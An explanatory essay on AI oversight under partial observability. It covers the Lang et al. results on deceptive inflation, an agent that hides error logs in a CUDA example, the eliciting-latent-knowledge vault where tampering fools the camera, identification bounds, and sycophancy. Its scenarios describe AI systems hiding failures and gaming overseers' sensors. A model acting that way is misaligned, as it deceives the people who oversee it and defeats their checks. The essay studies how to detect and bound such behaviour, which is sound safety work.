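Theorem 4.5 of the paper shows that, when observations are deterministic, training can go wrong only through deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. For any policy, the return the overseer perceives equals the true return plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Suppose training picks a policy that looks better to the overseer than the truly best policy but is worse. Perceived return minus true return must then be larger for the chosen policy, so either its overestimate is larger (deceptive inflation) or its underestimate is smaller (overjustification).

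### What remains open when the developers know the overseer's beliefs

Developers who know what the overseer believes on seeing each log could correct for it. Theorem 5.2 describes what the comparisons would then determine. It uses the following symbols:

- G is the return function, written as a column with one number for each trajectory.
- B is the belief matrix, with one row for each possible observation and one column for each trajectory. Each entry is the probability the overseer gives to that trajectory after making that observation, so every row sums to 1. The product BG lists the believed returns.
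- ker B, the kernel of B, contains every column G′ for which BG′ = 0. These are changes to the returns that average to zero under each of the overseer's beliefs.
- Γ is the matrix that adds up the rewards along each trajectory, so that G = ΓR.
- im Γ, the image of Γ, contains every return function that some reward function can produce.

The derivation is short. Comparisons reveal differences between believed returns. Another return function G̃ therefore predicts the same comparisons as G exactly when BG̃ = BG + c for some constant c. Because each row of B sums to 1, averaging a constant leaves it unchanged, so B(G̃ − G − c) = 0. The difference G′ = G̃ − G − c is therefore in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because G̃ and G both come from reward functions and so does a constant return (give every state the same reward). The same steps work in reverse, so the return functions that fit the feedback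 are exactly

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ.

If the overseer sees everything, each belief puts probability 1 on the right trajectory, so ker B contains only zero. This reproduces the result for full observation. If the overseer sees less, ambiguity may remain.

In the CUDA example, the overseer's feedback does not determine which policy is best. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. If the overseer thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback fixes only the average value of the two kinds of success. We can therefore add 1 to the value of success with errors suppressed and subtract 1 from the value of success with normal logging without changing any of the overseer's comparisons. But at a 50% success rate, this lowers the expected return from normal logging from 3.5 to 3 and raises the return from suppression from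 3 to 3.5, so the best policy is now to hide errors.

In a second example, the agent has installed Python and may add NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves nothing in the log, so the overseer cannot tell this quiet success from stopping after Python. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success but annoys the overseer. The return function is still unambiguous. The states that make up "stop after Python" also appear in trajectories that the overseer can recognize, such as visible failures, and feedback on those trajectories determines the value of stopping. Given that value and the overseer's known belief about which outcome the short log reflects, feedback on that log determines the value of quiet success. In the theorem, im Γ excludes changes to the returns that no assignment of rewards to states could produce.

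Lang and colleagues tested both examples with a simulated overseer. They fitted a reward function to the overseer's exact choice probabilities, once in the standard way and once with the overseer's beliefs built in, and computed the best policy for each.

| Setting | Truly best action | Standard training | Training with known beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA: 50% success, 50% suspicion of hiding | install, log errors | install, hide errors | install, hide errors |
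| CUDA: 10% success, 90% suspicion of hiding | stop | install, log errors | stop |
| NumPy: 50% success, 90% trust in quiet success | install quietly | stop | install quietly |
| NumPy: 50% success, 10% trust in quiet success | install quietly | install with long log | install quietly |

Knowing the overseer's beliefs led to the best action in three of the four settings. In the first setting it made no difference, and the agent still hid its errors. More data would not have helped, because the method already had the exact probabilities. The second setting has the same CUDA ambiguity, and the researchers attribute its correct result to luck. The theory guaranteed only the two NumPy results, so the table supports modeling beliefs less strongly than three successes out of four would suggest. The paper also constructs a case where some objectives that fit the feedback lead to worse behavior than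 simply maximizing what the overseer sees.

### A small example with ratings

The algebra is easiest to follow with two outcomes and an overseer who gives direct ratings instead of comparisons. An agent finishes a job, and the log looks clean. Either the job succeeded honestly, which is worth x to the overseer, or it failed and the agent hid the failure, which is worth y. The overseer gives 80% to honest success and 20% to a hidden failure, and rates what they see at 3.4. So

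0.8x + 0.2y = 3.4.

If x is the value of honest success and y is the value of a hidden failure, the pair (5, −3) fits the feedback, since 4 − 0.6 = 3.4. The pair (3, 5) also fits, since 2.4 + 1 = 3.4, but a model trained on it would learn to hide failures, because it values a hidden failure more than honest success. The identified set is the whole line y = 17 − 4x, and every pair on it with x below 3.4 rewards hiding.

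An assumption can shorten the line. If the analyst knows that both values lie between −10 and 10, then x lies between 1.75 and 6.75, and both kinds of objective still fit the feedback. If the analyst knows that a hidden failure is never worth more than 0, then x is at least 4.25. The exact values are still unknown, but honest success is worth more than a hidden failure under every objective that remains.

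Suppose the overseer judges a second job with a less reassuring log. They consider the two outcomes equally likely and give a rating of 1, so 0.5x + 0.5y = 1. The pair (3, 5) would give a rating of 4, so only (5, −3) satisfies both equations.

The overseer did not have to find out what happened in either job. The second log helped because it changed the overseer's beliefs without changing how much they care about each outcome. That is an exclusion restriction like the one for rainfall, and it would fail if, for instance, a hidden failure did more harm in the second job than in the first.

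The calculation also relies on the analyst being right about what the overseer believes. Suppose the second log reassured the overseer, who moved to 90/10 and gave a rating of 4.2. An analyst who still assumed 50/50 would get x = 2.87 and y = 5.53, and would train the model to hide failures. The data would not reveal the mistake, because the two equations have an exact solution under either assumption. A third log, for which the overseer held different beliefs, would provide a check.

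Lang and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.4 that when there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes an at most proportional error in the inferred returns. The constant of proportionality can be large if the overseer's beliefs barely vary. The inferred value of a hidden failure moves from −3 to −2.36 if the analyst assumes 50/50 for the second log when the truth is 53/47, and from −3 to 0.84 if the analyst assumes 75/25 when the truth is 78/22.

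### When the feedback is enough

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) generalizes this approach. Lang and Forré doubt that people hold probabilities over whole trajectories, and instead suppose that people think in terms of *features*, such as whether a program is valid or has a security flaw. The overseer's value for a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, and their rating applies the same weights to the features they believe it has. The analyst is assumed to know which features each trajectory has and which the overseer believes it has, but not the weights.

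A model of the overseer's beliefs is *complete* if the overseer's ratings determine the return function. It is complete whenever the features of every possible trajectory are a linear combination of the features the overseer believes are present after seeing each observation. If the analyst has no prior knowledge of the feature weights, this condition is also necessary.

In the two-log example, the beliefs are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5). Honest success is (1, 0), which equals 5/3 of the first belief minus 2/3 of the second, so its value is the same combination of the ratings, 5/3 × 3.4 − 2/3 × 1 = 5. A hidden failure is (0, 1), which equals 8/3 of the second belief minus 5/3 of the first, so its value is −3. With only the first log, neither outcome is a multiple of the overseer's belief, so the model is incomplete.

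Prior knowledge can replace a missing observation. In one of the paper's examples, a child rates stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Ratings of four suitable stories determine the weight the child gives to each feature. Without the scary story, the other three ratings do not determine the weight on scariness, unless the analyst already knows that it is the exact opposite of the weight on moral lessons.

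In another example, an overseer rates four pieces of code. One has a security flaw that the overseer misses, and the overseer sees no flaws in the others. The analyst therefore cannot infer from the ratings how much the overseer dislikes flaws, and even an objective that rewards flaws fits the ratings perfectly. Adding a fifth piece of code, with a flaw the overseer notices, lets the analyst determine how much weight the overseer gives to flaws. The overseer still misses the earlier flaw, but this no longer matters because the analyst knows they missed it.

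So the overseer does not have to catch every problem, but must at least sometimes believe that each kind of problem has occurred. The result for the vault is surprisingly favorable if the overseer cares only about whether the diamond is there. They believe it is present in A cases and absent in B cases, so their ratings of those cases determine the value of both outcomes. A high rating on a C case would then show only that the overseer thought the diamond was there.

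To apply the inferred values to a C case, the analyst still needs a reporter that can tell whether the diamond is really in the vault. Getting that reporter is the hardest part, and knowing that the owners want the diamond kept safe does not provide it. Lang and Forré assume it is already available.

### Working with an approximate model of the overseer

Nobody has a full list of the features an overseer cares about, so Lang and Forré ask when an analyst can use a different belief model from the overseer's true one. One belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and ratings that the other can. If the analyst's model covers the overseer's true model and is also complete, the analyst can recover the correct return function from the ratings without knowing the true features.

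A broader model is more likely to cover the truth but less likely to be complete. If the analyst suspects that the overseer in the two-log example also cares about the log's length, the analyst can add a weight for length. The larger model covers the smaller one, but two ratings can't determine its three unknowns. In the paper's example, a hand must press a button on a small grid, and the overseer sees the grid only from below. A model that allows any reward for pressing at each position is incomplete, because a bonus in one position and an equal penalty in its mirror image cancel out in everything the overseer sees. Requiring mirror-image positions to have the same reward makes the model complete, and the model still covers an overseer who doesn't care about orientation.

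For practical use, they suggest taking features from the internal computation of a large AI model and using a second version of that model to stand in for the overseer's understanding. The second version could be the same model restricted to what the overseer saw, a model instructed to think like a typical evaluator, or an earlier, less capable copy. Developers would learn weights that predict the overseer's ratings from the second version's features, then apply those weights to the first version's features. The researchers call the stand-in the most speculative part of the proposal. A model told to imitate a person may produce that person's answers while its internal features still reflect the model's own information. Developers would then fit the weights to the wrong beliefs, as in the 90/10 example.

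### Inferring beliefs and values together

Trying to learn the overseer's beliefs from the same ratings does not resolve this difficulty in the two-log example. A different overseer could value honest success at −3 and a hidden failure at 5, and believe the chance of honest success is 20% after the first log and 50% after the second. The ratings would again be 3.4 and 1. This overseer likes hidden failures and thinks they are common, while the original overseer dislikes them and thinks they are rarer, but both give identical feedback. More logs do not help, because each one adds one new rating and one new unknown belief.

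The same problem affects inferences from behavior in general. A person's choices depend on what they value and on how well they pursue it. In the formula for comparisons, reversing the sign of both β and G changes nothing, so someone who reliably picks the better trajectory behaves exactly like someone with the opposite values who reliably picks the worse one. We usually rule out the second possibility by assuming that people are at least roughly rational, but their choices do not support that assumption.

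Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved several impossibility results, which Skalse and Abate (2024) summarize in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a method tries to learn both a person's values and the link between those values and behavior from one stream of data, some degenerate solutions will always fit the data without solving the problem. Preferring the simplest overall explanation does not rule them out. This is a serious objection to learning an overseer's beliefs and values from ratings alone, but it does not apply if the analyst has separate evidence about one of them.

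Such evidence will be imperfect. Skalse and Abate argue that a complete account of how preferences produce behavior would need to answer many of the main questions of psychology and decision science, so any practical model will be partly wrong. Most methods assume, for example, that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral about risk, despite extensive evidence against both. Skalse and Abate cite experiments in which a wrong model of behavior led to large errors in the inferred reward, although the errors shrank as the model improved.

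Overseers can provide separate evidence of their own beliefs. When they rate a log, they can also write down how likely they think it is that the agent hid a failure. In the two-log example, the original overseer would write 20% for the first log and the overseer with the opposite values would write 80%, so a single honest answer would show which of the two gave the ratings.

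## Bounding how a model will behave on cases nobody labelled

Developers who cannot tell which of the four remaining rules a model has learned can still calculate how often each rule would be right, using the vault's shares of use (70% A, 20% B, 8% C and 2% D).

| Rule | Wrong on | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| truth | nothing | 100% |
| both | D | 98% |
| either | C | 92% |
| belief | C and D | 90% |

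The model will therefore be right at least 90% of the time, provided it treats A and B cases the same way in use as it did in training. Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 implies that developers cannot rule out the belief rule, but they can still calculate how much accuracy they would lose if the model had learned it.

The range depends heavily on what the owners want to measure. The diamond is missing in 28 of every 100 cases. Of those 28, the model is certain to be right only about the 20 B cases, so it will report between 71% and 100% of missing diamonds. On C cases alone, its accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100%.

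### The worst-case bound

Manski's bound gives such a range without a list of rules. It began with a survey problem from 1989, which Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, uses as an opening example. Researchers interview a sample of homeless people and want to know what share of them will have a home six months later, but by then they can find only some of the sample. Suppose they find 80%, and half of those have a home. The share for the whole sample is

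0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × (share with a home among those not found).

The unknown share lies between 0 and 1, so the answer lies between 40% and 60%.

In general, if a fraction s of outcomes is observed and a fraction m of those are successes, the overall success rate lies between

sm and sm + (1 − s).

The width of the range is 1 − s, the fraction of outcomes that are missing. The bound is sharp, because the missing outcomes could be all failures, all successes, or any mixture. To narrow the range, the researchers would have to find a larger fraction of the people they interviewed.

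In the vault, a success is a correct answer. The labelled kinds of case make up 90% of uses and the model gets all of them right, so its accuracy is between 0.9 × 1 = 90% and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 100%. If it got 97% of those cases right, the range would be 87.3% to 97.3%.

This interval includes 95%, although none of the four rules has that accuracy. If the model answers every C case in the same way, as it does under each of the four rules, the sharp identified set contains just four numbers, and the interval is what Kline and Tamer call an outer set. If the model might catch some C cases and miss others, every value in the interval is possible.

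Wide worst-case bounds accurately describe what the data leave open, and narrowing them requires collecting better data or defending an assumption. The usual complaint is still that they are too wide. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similar calculation for surveys in 1954, and Manski reports that Cochran later played it down because the error figures were too large to be useful.

### What assumptions add, and what they cost

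The strongest common assumption is that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that the unobserved cases resemble the observed ones. In the vault, this assumption would put the model's accuracy at exactly 100%, which is wrong for three of the four rules, and the training data could never reveal the error. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, calls such an assumption non-refutable because the data contain nothing about the missing outcomes that could contradict it. The book also states a "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which holds that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

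**A cap on the overseer's error rate.** We have assumed that C and D cases make up 10% of uses, but the owners cannot read this figure off the screen. C and D are exactly the cases the overseer gets wrong, so their share of uses is the overseer's error rate. All four rules are right whenever the overseer is, so a cap on the overseer's error rate also caps the model's. With a cap of 5%, the model's accuracy is at least 95%, and with a cap of 20% it is at least 80%. Without a cap, accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, even though the model fits every training label.

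A cap based on past experience relies on records that may be incomplete or out of date. A successful theft may leave no record that the camera was wrong, and a cap that held last year can fail when more skilled robbers arrive. Opening the vault on randomly chosen days would provide better evidence, but that requires collecting new data.

In some studies of treatments, Manski assumes monotonicity, meaning that a stronger treatment never produces a lower outcome. Economists similarly assume that demand curves slope downward. For the vault, we could assume that the model's accuracy never rises as the tampering gets subtler.

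Suppose crude tampering accounts for 3% of uses, moderate tampering for 3% and expert tampering for 2%. Developers have correct labels for the moderate kind only, and the model gets 80% of those cases right. Together with A and B, this gives 92.4 correct answers per 100 uses. The model may be right or wrong on another 7 (3 crude, 2 expert and 2 D cases), so its accuracy lies between 92.4% and 99.4%. Under monotonicity, it gets at least 80% of the crude cases right and at most 80% of the expert ones, which narrows the range to between 94.8% and 99%.

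The lower bound rises only because of the crude cases, so the model could still miss every expert theft. Monotonicity could also be false. If the technician who staged the moderate cases always used the same equipment, the model might recognize the traces it leaves and still miss a cruder fake made another way.

**A limit on wrong labels.** So far, every label used to measure the model's accuracy has been correct. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, ask what remains when some of the data are wrong, but no more than a known share λ. If q is the share of answers that match the labels, the true accuracy lies in one of two ranges, cut off at 0 and 1:

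- q − λ to q + λ if the errors can follow any pattern (*corrupted* data)
- (q − λ)/(1 − λ) to q/(1 − λ) if errors are unrelated to what is being measured (*contaminated* data)

Suppose a model matches 97% of an auditor's labels and up to 5% of the labels are wrong. With corrupted data, the model's accuracy could be as low as 92%, because it might match every wrong label. With contaminated data, the correctly labelled cases are a representative sample of all cases. At worst, the model matches 92 of every 95 correct labels, so its accuracy is at least 96.8%. The upper limit is 100% in both cases.

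The corrupted range is the right one for an overseer who believes a camera, although the contaminated range is narrower. Such an overseer's errors fall on C cases, and a model that follows the belief rule makes the same errors. If the auditor's labels also cover only 90% of uses, the lower limit falls further, to 0.9 × 92% = 82.8%.

An analyst needs some basis for choosing λ. Horowitz and Manski cite a robust statistics textbook's claim that routine data usually contain 1% to 10% gross errors. Robust statisticians look for single estimates that such errors do not change much. Horowitz and Manski object that it is unclear why anyone should report a single estimate of a quantity that the data can only bound.

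### When people choose which cases to check

Missing labels do the most harm when the unlabelled cases differ systematically from the labelled ones. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates this problem, called *selective labels*, with bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court. What an algorithm learns from the defendants whom judges chose to release may not apply well to those who were jailed.

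Human review of an AI system's answers can have the same problem. Suppose reviewers check 600 of 1,000 answers, choosing the ones that are easy to check, and find 97% of them correct. The accuracy for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 58.2%, if the unchecked answers are all wrong, to 98.2%, if they are all correct. Reporting 97% for the whole set would mean assuming that the hard answers are correct as often as the easy ones.

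*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets an exact answer by assuming that labels are missing at random among cases with the same recorded features, and that every kind of case has some chance of being labelled. The first assumption can fail when a judge notices something in court that never enters the record, and the second fails in the vault, where nobody ever labels a C case correctly.

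*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) addresses kinds of case that almost never get labelled, such as offenders whom the law makes ineligible for bail. It proposes learning from experts' decisions where they are very confident, and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. This is reasonable if confident experts are usually right. It would be a serious mistake in the vault, because the overseer is as confident about C cases as about A cases. The method would label C cases "yes" and so favor the belief rule.

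Differences between decision makers can also help. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a bail study that used the random assignment of cases to judges. The defendants released by more lenient judges provide evidence about the kind of defendant a stricter judge would detain.

The same idea applies to two reviewers who receive random halves of a model's answers and judge correctly whatever they check. The first checks 50% of the answers and finds 98% of those right, so accuracy on that half lies between 49% and 99%. The second checks 90% and finds 90% of those right, which gives a range of 81% to 91%. Because the halves are random, the model's accuracy is the same in both, so it must lie in both ranges, which here means between 81% and 91%. The model therefore got between 64% and 84% of the first reviewer's unchecked answers right, far below the 98% for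 the checked ones.

The source with the narrowest range need not be the most informative. In an example from Manski, data on three clinicians' patients give ranges for the survival rate of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If all three clinicians' patients have the same chance of survival, that chance lies between 0.5 and 0.6. The second and third ranges are enough to establish this, so the narrowest range, 0.4 to 0.7, adds no information.

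Unlike missing at random, this assumption is one the data can refute. If the ranges had not overlapped, the patients could not all have had the same chance of survival. But for the vault, comparing overseers would not help if they all watched the same camera, because none of them would label a C case correctly.

### Detecting a decision maker's mistakes

Selective labels also make it hard to tell how well people make decisions. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2021) studies judges who release or detain defendants before trial. The records show how often released defendants fail to appear in court, but not how often detained defendants would have failed to appear, what each judge noticed in the courtroom, or how much the judge minds each kind of error.

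The test works because a judge who predicts accurately and weighs the two errors in the same way for everyone will release people below some level of risk and detain people above it. No group of released defendants should then fail to appear more often than any group of detained defendants would have. Suppose 40% of released defendants with long records fail to appear, while at most 25% of detained defendants with short records would have done so. The judge could have done better by detaining more people with long records and releasing more with short ones.

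This conclusion requires two assumptions. The first is an exclusion restriction: the length of a defendant's record affects the judge's estimate of risk but not how much the judge minds a wrong decision. Without it, the judge may care more about avoiding the wrongful detention of people with long records. The second is the 25% limit on the missing outcomes. If the limit were 100%, the judge may have seen clear signs in court that each detained person would abscond. Rambachan proves that if all recorded characteristics may affect the judge's preferences, or if the missing outcomes may take any value, the data cannot establish a mistake, except in unusual cases where the limits on the missing outcomes already rule out useful private information.

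New York City assigns cases to judges almost at random, which makes it possible to bound the missing outcomes. Using data from 2008 to 2013, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting who will fail to appear. Their decisions respond too little to the difference between clearly low-risk and clearly high-risk defendants. The true share could be higher, because a judge can pass the test and still predict badly.

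The method could be applied to an engineer's decisions to approve or reject code written by an AI system. People eventually see whether approved code fails, but rejected code never runs. The method works only if people eventually discover the approved mistakes, so it would work for code that crashes but not for a theft that leaves the camera still showing a diamond.

### Bounding an agent's choices in a new environment

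Developers may want to predict what an AI system will do as well as how accurate it will be. Bellot and colleagues derive bounds for an agent that someone has observed in one environment and plans to use in another. They assume the agent picks the decision with the best expected result according to its own internal model of cause and effect. Results are scored from 0 to 1.

An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its internal model gives the right probabilities for what follows each decision there. It might be reasonable to assume that an agent is grounded in an environment where it was trained by reinforcement learning. Grounding doesn't determine what the agent expects in a new environment. The agent's *preference gap* between two decisions is the difference between the results it expects from them in the new environment. The observer wants to know whether that gap is positive under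 all the internal models that fit the record, or negative under all of them.

The agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision, because some other decision is better under all of these models. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out every decision but one. When there are only two decisions, the two conditions are the same.

In the medical example from earlier, the record covers blood pressure as well as recovery. For every 100 patients on each treatment, it shows:

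| | Blood pressure on target | Blood pressure off target |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 40 recover, 0 do not | 20 recover, 40 do not |
| Treatment 2 | 20 recover, 20 do not | 20 recover, 40 do not |

Once everyone takes the drug that puts blood pressure on target, a grounded AI must still predict that the 40 patients who were already on target will respond as before. It can predict anything for the other 60, because nobody has observed how they respond with their blood pressure on target. This is Manski's missing-data problem again, with 60% of the outcomes missing. The AI could predict that treatment 1 will work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of patients, and treatment 2 for anywhere from 20% to 80%.

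The preference gap for treatment 1 over treatment 2 is therefore at least 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and at most 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Because this range includes both negative and positive values, an observer cannot predict from the record which treatment will be chosen.

Theorem 1 of the paper covers the general case, in which the agent also sees some context c before deciding, such as the patient's age. The new environment fixes a variable at the value z. For each decision, let

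- a be the probability of c and z occurring together in the old environment
- b be the probability of z not occurring there
- m be the average result when c and z occurred together.

The lowest result the agent could expect from the decision is ma/(a + b), and the highest is (ma + b)/(a + b). The agent is weakly predictable if and only if the lowest result for one decision is above the highest for another. Otherwise, there are always two internal models that fit the record but lead to different choices. The medical example has no context, so a = 0.4 and b = 0.6 for both treatments. The average result m is 1 for treatment 1 and 0.5 for treatment 2, which gives the same ranges as before.

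The bounds tighten as the new situation becomes more common in the old environment, because the agent has fewer unseen responses to guess. We can see this by changing the share of patients whose blood pressure was already on target while keeping their recovery rates at 100% and 50%.

| Share already on target | Range of the preference gap | Can the observer predict the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.40 to 0.80 | no |
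| 70% | 0.05 to 0.65 | yes, treatment 1 |
| 90% | 0.35 to 0.55 | yes, treatment 1 |

Once the share passes two thirds, the AI must prefer treatment 1 whatever it believes about the remaining patients. Watching the agent in several environments can also help, especially if some of them fix part of what the new environment will fix.

The observer needs to know what will change. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will be different, the gap can take any value from −1 to 1, so the record rules out nothing. Partial information narrows that range. Suppose the AI moves to an older population in which 90% of patients have the blood-pressure value that 40% had before, and nobody knows why the share is higher. For patients with that value, the gap then lies between −0.55 and 1.

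The bounds also depend on assumptions about the agent. When Bellot and colleagues let the AI's beliefs about the old environment be slightly wrong, the range in the original example widened from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.55, 0.88]. They found these limits by sampling beliefs close to the true probabilities, so the exact range could be wider. The theorems also assume unlimited data and an environment without feedback loops. They don't use an AI system's statements about what it would do, since those may not match its actions.

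The most important assumption here is that the observer knows the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues relax it by supposing that the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, which is satisfied in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers by the official measure. The gap then lies between −0.64 and 0.82.

In the vault, where the goal is unknown, being right and agreeing with the overseer are perfectly correlated in training. This gives no information about C cases, because they never occurred in training. For them a = 0 and b = 1, so the formulas allow any expected result from 0 to 1 for "yes" and for "no". A strong correlation between goals can narrow the bounds only where the old environment contained some examples of the new situation.

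## Collecting data that separates the rules

Developers can find separating cases only if the overseer is sometimes wrong about whether the diamond is present. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) state more generally that, for systems that learn from people's preferences, every combination of the features that influence people's judgments must have some chance of appearing in the data. If two features always appear together, nobody can tell which one matters. In the vault's training set, the overseer believes the diamond is present exactly when it is. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately altering examples to break such links, instead of collecting more of what users happen to produce.

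### Labels from someone who knows more

A trusted operator who planned the tampering can label a C case correctly if they know what really happened. As in the example of the hundred camera weaknesses, these labels rule out a reporter that simulates the observer, but not one that simulates a person who has thought of every weakness people can understand.

Christiano and colleagues model a person's understanding of the world as a *Bayes net*, a network of variables connected by probabilities, and assume that the operator and the observer share the same one. The two differ only in that the operator has looked at a part of the net that the observer overlooked. A reporter that makes the best inference it can within this net would miss the operator's tampering only where the predictor also missed it, and in those cases the direct translator would be wrong too.

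The two reporters give different answers when the tampering depends on something missing from the human net. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as an example, a fact about transistors that lets an attacker corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. AI assistants might teach the operator such facts, but a reporter that bases its answers on the operator's improved understanding would then fit the labels too.

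Operator labels can still help a lot. Suppose people could understand 7 of the 8 C cases in every 100 uses. With correct labels on those 7 and on the D cases, a model that fits its labels is right at least 99% of the time, up from 90%. Accuracy might fall if a search procedure then picked actions that the reporter described as safe. The search would tend to select plans that the reporter gets wrong, so the C cases that people can't understand would become more common.

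### Held-out sensors and later outcomes

Developers could also give the person who writes the labels a second set of sensors, such as more cameras or a seismograph, and never ask the predictor to forecast them. This works if the extra sensors catch tampering that the camera misses and the model cannot work out what they show. (A person must also be able to read them. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams laser measurements to a human who cannot interpret them.)

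In a follow-up post for the Alignment Research Center, the group behind the 2021 report, Christiano objects that the reporter could predict the held-out sensors too. It would then give the answer a person would reach after seeing all the readings. This need not take much more computation than simulating a person with one camera. The AI might detect the new sensors, or infer from the developers' past behavior where they tend to put them. If it was unsure whether a sensor existed, it could still predict what the sensor would show.

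A reader of the post replied that developers control the data, so they could collect all of it before installing the sensors and leave out any record of their own past actions. A model trained on that data would be unlikely to plan around the sensors. This may protect a system trained before the sensors are installed, but it helps less with the reporter, because labels written with the help of the new sensors contain information about what those sensors showed.

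Suppose a scale under the pedestal exposes 6 of the 8 C cases in every 100 uses. The labels now exclude the belief rule for an overseer with only a camera. But the overseer still wrongly labels the other 2 cases "yes". If the model can recognize those cases, the mistakes are learnable in the sense of Theorem 5.1. The scale therefore gives the developers a better overseer, but makes that overseer's belief rule harder to tell from the truth rule.

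Another proposal is to train a model to predict a sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, and then use it to predict readings for sensors that nobody built. Every description in the training data refers to a real sensor, so if the model can detect that a described sensor does not exist, it may base its prediction on something odd having happened to the data. Some tampering might also be undetectable by any sensor. Christiano imagines tiny machines that replace every object in the room with a convincing copy and produce a yolk if someone breaks an egg.

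Waiting can also supply labels. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Nobody could check the inference until Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from the calculated position. In the vault, an appraiser might examine the diamond a year later and expose a fake. Such a label is correct if the appraisal is reliable and nobody has touched the diamond in the meantime. It excludes a reporter that states what the overseer believes today, but not one that forecasts what the overseer will believe after the appraisal. The two reporters differ only on thefts that eventually come to light, and a fake that fools the appraiser would get the label "yes".

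An AI could also help the owners investigate after the event, for instance by guiding them through building an X-ray machine. Christiano objects that a thief may already have tampered with the instruments, and that an AI able to fake a picture of a diamond could also fake signs of tampering in an untouched vault. Developers might therefore count only signs that take few steps to reveal. In Christiano's illustration, tampering that took 10N + 100 steps takes N steps to expose. Tampering that took 200 steps therefore takes 10 more to expose, while tampering that took 3,100 steps takes 300. Because someone could tamper with an untouched vault and then expose the tampering in only 210 steps, the vault with 3,100 steps of tampering would look safer than the untouched one.

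Christiano says these failures are possible but does not estimate how likely they are. Extra sensors and later checks may well catch most real tampering, but they cannot guarantee that the belief rule loses reward.

### Shifting the overseer's belief

Developers can use an instrument to learn about a trained model without any correct labels. Suppose they decide at random, case by case, whether to replace the camera's picture with a recording that shows the diamond. Because the choice is random, the diamond is there equally often with and without the recording, and nobody has to look inside to establish this. The overseer believes the diamond is there in 100% of cases with the recording and in 78% without it (the A and C cases). Dividing the change in the model's answers by the change in the overseer's belief gives the model's response to belief, as with rainfall and demand.

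| Rule | "Yes" with the recording | "Yes" without it | Response to belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| truth | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| both | 72% | 70% | 0.09 |
| either | 100% | 80% | 0.91 |
| belief | 100% | 78% | 1 |

A few hundred cases would be enough to distinguish the bottom two rules from the top two. The truth rule and the "both" rule differ by only two percentage points, so distinguishing them would take about 4,000 cases in each group, enough for the gap to reach twice its standard error.

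The exclusion restriction requires that the recording affect the answers only through what the overseer would believe. It fails if the model recognizes the recording as a test and answers differently for that reason. The result is also ambiguous if the answers don't change. A model that says "yes" to everything would show no change, and so would one that simulates a more careful person who would have spotted the recording. The model simulating that person could still be wrong about tampering that no person understands.

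Letting the people involved make the choice would bias the comparison. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask a language model about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them that way. A developer who compared ratings of technical and plain answers would partly be comparing experts with everyone else.

Among training methods, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* comes close to using such a shift. In one experiment, a language model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Each prompt also described how suggestible the evaluator was, which changed the reward without changing the sum. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned s, the evaluator's suggestibility, which ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. The researchers then described an evaluator with s = 0, a value absent from training.

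The rate of false agreement fell to 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for training without descriptions and 47.6% for training with shuffled descriptions. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, of which six responded strongly to the description and three stayed as sycophantic as the original model. The setting was also easier than the vault because the training data already contained separating cases with correct rewards. Whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer earned more than accepting it.

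The paper's other experiment had none. The researchers trained a model on politically slanted text, with a description of the slant in each prompt, and then asked for unbiased text. The model was even-handed in 64.8% of cases, versus 49.8% when trained without the descriptions. But it had scored 82.0% before this training, so the descriptions may have recovered an ability it already had. Developers who ask a model for the answer a perfect overseer would give similarly depend on the model having an accurate concept of a perfect overseer.

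### Several raters with independent errors

We can estimate raters' error rates even if nobody knows the right answers. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method for this in 1979 and applied it to anaesthetists who disagreed about patients' fitness for surgery. They assumed that each case has one true answer and that, given that answer, raters make mistakes independently of each other. Their method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then uses those rates to weight the votes and update the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

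For a yes/no question, the unknowns are the share of cases whose true answer is yes and two error rates for each rater. The data are the frequencies of each possible pattern of answers, one of which is redundant because they add up to 100%. Two raters give 3 usable frequencies for 5 unknowns, and three raters give 7 for 7 unknowns.

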